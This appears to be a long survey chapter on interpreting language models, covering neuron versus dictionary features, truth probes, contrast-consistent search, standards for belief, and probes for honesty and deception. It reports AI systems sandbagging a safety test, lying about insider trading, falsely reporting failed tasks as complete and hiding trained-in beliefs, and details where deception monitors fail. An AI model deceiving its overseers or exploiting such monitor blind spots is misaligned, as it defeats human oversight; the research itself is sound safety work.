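Part of a language model's computation singles out particular units. Within each layer, the model computes a list of intermediate numbers, called neurons, and applies a fixed function to each one separately. If the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, two neurons with the values 3 and −4 become 3 and 0. If the model instead applied ReLU along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the values would be 0 and −5, and both would become 0. Mixing the neurons before this step therefore changes what the model computes, not just how an analyst describes it. Researchers often train dictionaries on the activations that pass between layers, where no comparable step singles out each number.

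Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Two later findings challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

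These results weaken the claim that only a learned dictionary can make a model intelligible. Neurons have an advantage over dictionary features because they don't change when the analyst picks another seed or dictionary size. But their labels still depend on the analyst's judgement. The analyst has to decide what counts as one function, and treating positive and negative activations separately makes it easier for a neuron to have only one. Anthropic's finding is compatible with a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. And if a property such as deception involves hundreds of neurons, the analyst has to decide which belong together.

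Neurons are specific to one model, and retraining the model from another starting point would produce different ones. Finding a feature in several models would be better evidence that it isn't an accident of one training run. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, Junxuan Wang and others have identified corresponding dictionary features in models with different architectures. However, such models learn from similar texts, and researchers usually train the dictionaries they compare by similar methods, so either could produce some of the agreement.

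### Where invariance is too strict and too lax

A test that counts a feature as real only when every method finds it will reject some real features. For example, Gemma-2-2B used the information that "short" starts with S even though the dictionary feature for that property did not activate. Johnson could answer that only adequate descriptions count and a dictionary with such a gap isn't adequate. That is fair, but Chanin and colleagues found the gap with a probe and ablation, not by comparing dictionaries. The analyst therefore needs other evidence about which descriptions are adequate before she can ask what they have in common.

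Rare features tend to be less stable. In GPT-2, stable features were active on an average of 0.44 per cent of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across seeds. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Such a dictionary may suit general use, but it could leave out a rare feature for deception.

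Agreement can also be misleading, because methods with a common bias will make the same mistake. Every dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and training more of them with new seeds would not have exposed the cause. Johnson gives the example of Zipf's law, which says that the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Psychologists once explained this by the way people process language, but the law also holds for random strings of letters and for changes in income. Its regular appearance in human writing is therefore not evidence of anything psychological.

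Agreement between methods counts for more when they have different weaknesses. A probe depends on the analyst's labels but not on a dictionary's sparsity penalty, while a dictionary is trained with that penalty but without labels. Neurons depend on neither until the analyst interprets them. A shared bias is a less likely explanation if a probe, several designs of dictionary and a group of neurons all separate deceptive answers from honest ones on new subjects, and ablating what each method found changes the same answers. This is especially so if the analyst used different texts for each method. If the methods give her different directions, she should check whether those directions lie in the same small subspace, such as a plane, before she concludes that the model has no such feature.

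## Features for truth and honesty

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. To look for one, researchers usually have the model read statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". They record the activation at the final full stop and train a linear probe to separate the true statements from the false. The probe often does this almost perfectly, but it is harder to show that the property it detects is truth.

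### Four properties that usually go together

The statement "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and the model presumably accepts it. It is also something people commonly say and a likely continuation of a text about Paris. A probe trained on such statements might detect any of these four properties, so an analyst needs statements that have only one of the properties to tell which it detects. For example, if a small model always gives 1,786 as the answer to 37 × 48, it presumably accepts "37 × 48 = 1,786", although the correct answer is 1,776.

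| Statement | True | The model accepts it | People commonly say it | Likely in its context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "37 × 48 is not 1,786." | yes | no | no | no |
| "37 × 48 is not 1,776." | no | yes | no | no |
| "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", in a medical textbook | no | no | yes | no |
| "The capital of Italy is Madrid", in a text where this sentence has already appeared five times | no | no | no | yes |

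With many statements of each kind, the analyst could see which kind scores high. Catching a model in a lie requires a direction that tracks what the model accepts, because a lie is something the speaker believes is false, and it is usually but not always false in fact.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in their training data, or roughly what people commonly say. The paper suggests that training might produce such a feature because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that registers whether a text has been accurate so far can better predict the rest. If so, truth and likelihood will be hard to separate in ordinary text.

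### Contrast-consistent search

Labels record what the analyst believes, so she can't supply them for questions she can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They called their method contrast-consistent search.

For each yes-no question, the method uses two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activation for each, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

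[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when one of the probabilities is 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could minimise the consistency loss alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, or the confidence loss alone by giving every text 0. Using both losses still doesn't identify the true answers, because a probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation of the probe's output was more accurate on the test questions.

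Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This hardly affected most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. In that model, at least, the method seemed to detect something other than the most likely next word.

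### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, can do as well on the two losses as a probe for truth. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and its confidence loss is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.

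They also proved that any probe has rivals with exactly the same loss, even if its own loss isn't zero. Any other way of sorting the questions yields a rival if one replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever that sorting disagrees with the probe. The proof uses a slightly corrected version of the confidence loss. Like Quine's equivalent grammars, the rivals can't be told apart by the evidence that the method uses.

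The proofs show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can take such a form or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50 per cent), and many probes sorted the texts perfectly by the random word.

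Such a probe satisfies the consistency loss only if it gives a high probability to "positive" followed by "Banana" and a low one to "negative" followed by "Banana", and does the reverse for "Shed". It therefore detects a combination of two words. A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations already encode the combination, so the model had computed it, even though an analyst would be unlikely to look for it.

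The other experiments were more realistic. When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt contained examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies, because she disliked capitalism. When given new texts about companies without her answer, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

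Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the first Alice experiment might only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model represents what Alice believes. But their general argument doesn't depend on this experiment. A model that predicts text by many kinds of people has a use for features that represent what each kind believes. A coherent person's beliefs obey the same logic as the truth, so adding more logical constraints would not exclude the features that represent them.

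An analyst could list such features and pick the right one if there were only a few, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many. A more promising idea is to use unlabelled hard questions to find candidates, then choose among them with easy questions whose answers people know. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised* considers this method, but still lists the presence of features more prominent than truth as an unsolved problem. The easy questions would also have to distinguish the truth feature from the other candidates, or the analyst might choose the feature for what most people believe.

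### The word "not"

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used short, unambiguous statements about cities, numbers and translations, each labelled true or false. They found that the true and false statements formed separate clusters in the models' activations, and computed the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Moving activations along this direction could make a model treat false statements as true, and moving them the opposite way could make it treat true statements as false.

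*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes with a control that sees only the words of each statement. A probe trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another was 97 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, in models of both 13 and 70 billion parameters. The control scored 49 per cent, so shared wording doesn't explain the transfer. But when the probe was trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, it scored 7 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. The control scored 0 per cent, perhaps because it had learned that a statement is true if its first number is big, a rule that fails when "smaller" replaces "larger".

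Negation causes a similar problem. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier test of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements without the word "not". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated statements, even if the probes had trained on other negated statements. They also found contrast-consistent search unreliable when they rephrased statements with negations.

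In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation based on two directions. One follows truth in general, and the other follows truth in plain statements but reverses in negated ones. In a simplified version, each statement has these scores:

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | 1 | −1 |
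| Paris is not in France. | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on the two plain statements could use either direction's score. If it uses the reversing direction, it gets every negated statement wrong. If it adds the two scores, it gives every negated statement 0, so it can't sort them. Training on both kinds of statement favours the general direction. The reversing direction may also have little to do with truth. Its score is 1 whenever the statement mentions a city and the country it belongs to, so it could just reflect that "Paris" goes with "France".

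Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between these directions changes from layer to layer. They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair backwards. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. The same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them in the middle layers.

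At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. An analyst would conclude from layer 7 alone that the model has no general truth direction, but would not see from the middle layers alone how easily a probe can find something other than general truth.

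### Larger models and harder statements

More capable models seem to handle negation more consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. They failed even on plain statements in a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, so a probe can't construct a truth direction from just any activations.

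However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. They also studied only one layer of each model, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In a closely related model, Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong at that layer. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference between models.

Poulis and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, which share hardly any words with sums. This is good evidence that the direction is fairly general. But probes trained on simple sums did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three.

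Counting was difficult too. One task used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contain some information about the right count, but in a different direction. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could judge the statements correctly. If it couldn't, a direction for what the model accepts as true *should* fail on this task, because there would be no consistent judgement to detect.

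The broadest test so far is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and descriptions of ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The transfer to fiction and ethics makes "truth" a doubtful name for the direction the probe finds. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a story. In the ethical set, "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true because the behaviour is acceptable, whether or not anyone did it. A direction that sorts all these statements may track something wider, such as whether a statement fits what people generally accept.

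The same probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two sets of statements that the researchers classed as involving lies. In one set the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and in the other the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the sets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe can fail to transfer because training found a narrow direction even though a general one also existed.

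This reconciles many of the conflicting results, but there are reasons to doubt the general direction. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions that each worked across all the sets, so the model doesn't have one truth direction that every adequate probe must find. The training also included every set, which makes success on those sets unsurprising. They warn that such a probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

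They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the directions and measured the ratio of the probability it assigned to correct answers to the probability it assigned to wrong ones. On average, directions specific to one set multiplied this ratio by about 1.05, while the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93, slightly weakening the preference for correct answers. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses the specific ones. If so, an analyst could be monitoring the model with a direction that has no separate role in how the model works.

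### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Each is a matter of degree. One can apply them to a probe trained on plain statements about cities at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though some of the evidence has to come from similar probes.

**Accuracy** requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The city probe easily meets this standard, with nearly perfect scores on new statements about cities. But accuracy is a weak test by itself, because the analyst can only use settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to check online and that most Westerners believe.

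**Coherence** requires the probe's readings to respect logic, apply to compound statements and stay the same when a statement is reworded. At layer 25, the probe works on negated statements and those joined by "and". Bao and colleagues found that similar probes did worse with "or" than with "and" on some topics. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained a new probe, its direction was almost at right angles to the old one. This is only a partial failure of coherence, because the question changes the model's task as well as the wording.

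**Uniformity** requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. The city probe meets this requirement moderately well. Similar probes transfer to definitions and fiction, but this one fails on longer counting tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe couldn't be used to discover its beliefs about new subjects.

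**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If an analyst changes the model's reading for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed how models judged statements, but a direction that only favoured the word "True" could have the same effect. The steering effects that Ying and colleagues found were small. On present evidence, the city probe does worst on this standard, because those experiments didn't test whether a model uses such a direction when it gives advice or makes a plan.

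The probe detects a real regularity in the model and is considerably better than a list of memorised sentences, but what it detects falls short of a belief. Whether the model uses this regularity matters most for the claim that the model itself has the belief. A probe could be accurate and uniform enough for an analyst's purposes even if the model did not use the regularity.

### Propositions and attitudes

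Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes propositions from attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that a war has begun. An attitude is how a person or system relates to a proposition. Someone can believe that a war has begun, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and these attitudes have very different consequences. The distinction applies even to a perfect truth probe, because finding that a model represents a proposition doesn't show which attitude the model has towards it.

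Chalmers thinks one can distinguish belief-like states from goal-like ones without deciding whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat that registers 60 degrees and is set to 70 has one state that works roughly like a belief and another that works roughly like a goal, although both concern the temperature.

Current methods capture only part of this. To train a probe, the analyst needs to know the right answers. She can look up whether a statement is true, but she has no independent record of a model's goals. Dictionary features mostly seem to stand for concepts, so a model in which the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Chalmers adds that a feature named "sycophancy" might be active because the model is flattering someone, which it could do without representing the concept of flattery.

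The name "honesty" is ambiguous in the same way. A direction with that name might respond to honesty as a topic, to the truth of a statement, or to whether the model is answering honestly. The last two often coincide, but not always:

| Case | Is the statement true? | Is the model answering honestly? |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts that Canberra is Australia's capital and answers "Canberra". | yes | yes |
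| It accepts that the capital is Canberra and answers "Sydney". | no | no |
| It has wrongly learned that the capital is Sydney and answers "Sydney". | no | yes |
| It has wrongly learned that the capital is Sydney, tries to lie and answers "Canberra". | yes | no |
| It reads a user's claim that the capital is Sydney. | no | does not apply |

A model could answer dishonestly without having any feature for honesty. If a probe reliably detected what the model accepts, an analyst could apply it to the model's answers and treat a low score as a sign of a lie. The analyst would then be inferring the conflict between the answer and the belief, and the model need not represent it anywhere.

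### Evidence for a feature of answering honestly

Researchers often look for an honesty feature by changing the model's instructions. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) contrasts activations from prompts that include "Be honest with your answer" with those from prompts that include "Be a liar". A direction found from instructed lies may detect only the instruction, so it is weak evidence that the model represents its own honesty.

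Steering provides somewhat better evidence. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) used MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. Steering many layers, with the greatest strength in the middle of the range, made six of seven models more honest than they were with no steering or with steering in a single layer. Better factual knowledge can't explain the gain, because the benchmark compares each model with its own view. But the steering might have made the models less likely to follow a prompt that pressed them to lie, without strengthening a representation of honesty.

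The experiments on agreeing with users are harder to interpret than they appear. Ying and colleagues asked the model questions about science and mathematics, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on these cases detected them very well but failed on ordinary true and false statements, which could mean that the model represents its own dishonesty separately from truth.

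However, a model that changes its answer when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees may have changed its view. Its new answer would then be honest, and a probe for what it accepts should not react. The special probe might have detected deference to the user. Researchers could test this by asking the question again after the user has withdrawn the claim, or by letting the model bet on the answer in a task where agreeing with the user brings no advantage.

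For the statements by a "dishonest person", the prompt makes falsehoods the expected answers, so Ying and colleagues labelled *true* statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that detected truth should have an AUROC close to 0, and one that detected compliance with the prompt should have an AUROC close to 1. The results were near 0.5, which fits neither. The instruction seems to change the activations enough that the usual truth direction no longer separates true statements from false ones well.

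When a model plays a character, it is also unclear whether a probe detects the model's view or the character's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing probes fail to flag falsehoods that a model produces while playing someone who believes them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes also do much worse on models trained to hold beliefs that conflict with what they say.

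A more decisive test for an honesty feature would use the third and fourth cases about Australia's capital. The researcher would teach a model some falsehoods, confirm that it relies on them in other tasks, and then collect both sincere answers and lies about them. The instructions would be the same for both, perhaps in a game where the model chooses whether to lie. A truth direction would group the sincere mistakes with ordinary lies, because both are false, while an honesty direction would group them with ordinary honest answers. Steering along an honesty direction should also make the model repeat its mistakes more reliably.

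## Features for deception and intent

Deception normally involves a false statement, a speaker who believes it is false, and an aim to mislead the listener. People can also deceive with true statements, but most experiments on language models use false ones. A model asked for only wrong answers can say that the moon is made of cheese without deceiving anyone. The statement is false and the model presumably doesn't accept it, but the model isn't trying to mislead the user. Truth probes and standards for belief concern whether a statement is false and whether the speaker believes it is false. A feature for deceptive intent would also have to track the aim to mislead.

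### What else a deception feature could track

In experiments, deceptive answers usually differ from honest ones in other ways. The model may be playing a character, following an instruction to lie, writing about lies or using a sinister tone. A probe could learn to detect any of these instead of deception, so researchers need a separate comparison to rule out each one.

| Property | Deception without it | Honesty with it |
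|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | A true answer chosen to mislead | A sincere mistake |
| Role-play | An assistant hides a failed task from its user | An actor rehearses a liar's line |
| Instruction to lie | A lie that nobody requested | A reply of "Hello" after an instruction to lie |
| The topic of lying | A lie about train times | An accurate article about fraud |
| Villainous tone | A polite salesman's lie | A pirate gives the correct date |

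A feature for deception should be active in every case in the middle column and in none in the right-hand one.

### Probes trained on an instruction to deceive

Many recent studies start from probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team built the best-known of these by telling a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They inserted the same reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the", and trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. The reply breaks off before "largest" or "smallest", so the probe can't succeed by recognising false statements.

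The researchers scored each new reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played a trading bot that had acted on an illegal tip, and its manager asked whether it had used inside information. In another, the model deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe separated deceptive replies from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. These situations have little in common with statements about whales, so the probe had detected something fairly general.

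Anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that theirs caught 96 per cent of deceptive replies in a set of role-play scenes, at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies. Cooney repeated the experiment and found that the released code had set this threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the averages for whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. (The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the correction leaves it unchanged.)

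The general property that the probe detects need not be an intention to deceive, because the two halves of its training data differ only in the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting replies that stated no answer, so the model had nothing to lie about. Similar probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

A probe can score well even when the model it reads isn't deceiving anyone. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran records of tasks carried out by one model, Gemini, through another, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activations picked out the records in which Gemini had falsified something, with an AUROC of 0.979, although it had no access to any intentions Gemini may have had. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch most falsified records while raising few false alarms. This probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified records when its threshold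 allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent.

### Honest answers that set the probes off

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on answers that look deceptive but aren't. One was trained on the paired instructions. The other, as von Klinski and colleagues describe it, was trained on short scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Every answer counted as honest, so any answer a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

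| Test | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Reciting a liar's line in a rehearsal | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as an alien | below 36% | below 36% |
| Paraphrasing or translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |

In the recital test, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student with a false excuse, and has to say "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In the translation test, it translates an employee's false claim to be ill into Spanish. Both replies contain somebody else's lie, but the probes reliably flagged only the recital, so the presence of a lie in the text is not enough to explain the results. The probes may be responding to the model speaking as the liar. A more mundane possibility is that the model surrounded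 its translations and paraphrases with honest remarks about having kept the meaning, which lowered the average score.

The low rate for the alien may not mean much. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth, so the probe had no falsehood to detect. The peasant explains that the human eye can see evil spirits. On the peasant's answers, the two probes disagreed almost completely, so at most one of them can be tracking deception.

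These results are strong evidence that the probes don't detect an aim to mislead. The probes could still detect known falsehoods. A model that answers sarcastically or plays "wrong answers only" presumably recognises that its answers are false, so a detector of known falsehoods should respond to them. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes in one model.

### Behavioural, functional and causal evidence

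Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three levels of evidence they have. Suppose an assistant on a used-car website tells customers that a car has never been in an accident, although its records show one.

**Behavioural** evidence shows how often the assistant does this under a stated set of prompts and scoring rule. **Functional** evidence shows what the behaviour leads to, such as customers believing the car is undamaged. The effect has to hold across different wordings and settings, and if it concerns people, researchers normally have to test it on people, not just ask another model to judge. **Causal-mechanistic** evidence shows why the assistant does it. The cause could be a reward for sales during training, a line in the prompt or an internal feature. To establish the cause, researchers have to change it, observe the predicted change in behaviour and rule out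 other explanations.

Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study of refusal by Andy Arditi and colleagues as a good example of causal work. Arditi's team found a direction in several models, and when they ablated it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests hardly changed.

A study can identify a narrow mechanism without showing that it harms anyone, so the levels are not successive steps. They also don't exactly match the three claims about a direction. Decodability is only a correlation, while both claims about use need causal evidence. The claim that a model uses a direction as deceptive intent also needs contrasts, such as between a lie and a rehearsal. Gupta and colleagues think readers tend to take words like "deception" as causal claims even when a study has only measured behaviour.

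One objection is that such standards could delay action on a serious risk, as demands for more evidence once delayed the regulation of tobacco. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or further investigation, and that their standards apply to how researchers describe a finding. This seems right, since a company can investigate every alarm from a probe without deciding whether the probe detects intent.

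### How to recognise an aim to mislead

To train or test a detector of intent, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

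A comparison from the study of animals helps separate intentional deception from other kinds. A stick insect's shape fools birds whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of the effect she expects on her opponent's beliefs, and would play differently if she expected a different effect. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs off to play, is harder to classify. It may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

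A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably deceives automatically, as an opossum does when it plays dead, rather than strategically like a poker player. To call its behaviour strategic, an analyst has to know what it would do in other circumstances. Intent is therefore harder to observe than falsehood, which she can check against the facts.

A researcher could test whether a feature represents intent to deceive by studying an agent that reports a failed task as finished. In one set of runs, the prompt doesn't mention the error log, and in a second it says the user has already read it. A false report can't mislead a user who has read the log, so an agent that aims to mislead should mostly stop making it, while an agent with a habit of reporting success should carry on. Mentioning the log might also remind the agent of the failure, so the researcher needs a third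 set of runs in which the prompt mentions the log but says the user hasn't seen it. A feature for intent should be active mainly when the user could still be fooled.

Biologists can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its belief from its action. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain. Smith and colleagues add that a model in a conversation only produces text, so there is often no separate action to contradict its words, as there is when someone who claims to be ill turns up at a football match.

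### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

Researchers usually get a model to deceive by putting it in a story. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, beginning "I snap to attention", and assured him that everything was secure. Under MASK's criteria, this reply would count as dishonest, but if the model was writing fiction, it was not deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

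Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and they struggled to make it stop. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it didn't persist in this way. The claim "I am Qwen" may therefore have been sincere, although a researcher who knew Gemini's real identity would naturally label it a lie.

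A third kind of case looks like deception but may be clumsy obedience. Researchers asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that the correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and asked it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to obstruct the project. A model that planned to mislead would be unlikely to announce it, though Gemma might have had such a plan and not been capable enough to hide it.

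Existing data sets contain simpler errors as well. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the 150 DeceptionBench scenarios they examined had at least one version that left out the fact the model was supposed to misrepresent. In one, a client asks the model to show a tax inspector a certificate for a donation, but the prompt never mentions that the donation is fictitious. Cooney had another model check the labels on answers to a set of questions about dangerous subjects. The model disagreed with 13 per cent of the labels on honest answers and 34 per cent of those on lies.

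The clearest labels for deceptive intent come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because that reasoning sometimes includes an explicit plan to deceive. But a probe tested only on such cases might detect written plans to deceive and miss any deception that the model doesn't write about.

Training a model to lie doesn't remove the difficulty, since the model may learn only to produce certain false sentences. Cooney surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Cooney's team therefore built 13 new models whose written reasoning mentions the hidden belief. One takes its user to be a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when asked.

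Probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when a prompt had requested the lies. On the models trained to lie, this fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, and part of the problem was a misplaced threshold. A language model that judged the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

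### One deception probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a single probe can detect every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on the small model Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, and each other factor for less than 3 per cent. They also wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment, and tested the probes on ten data sets.

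| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction to be "a deceptive person" | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each data set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

On a data set of MASK prompts that pressure a model to contradict well-known facts, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. The probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

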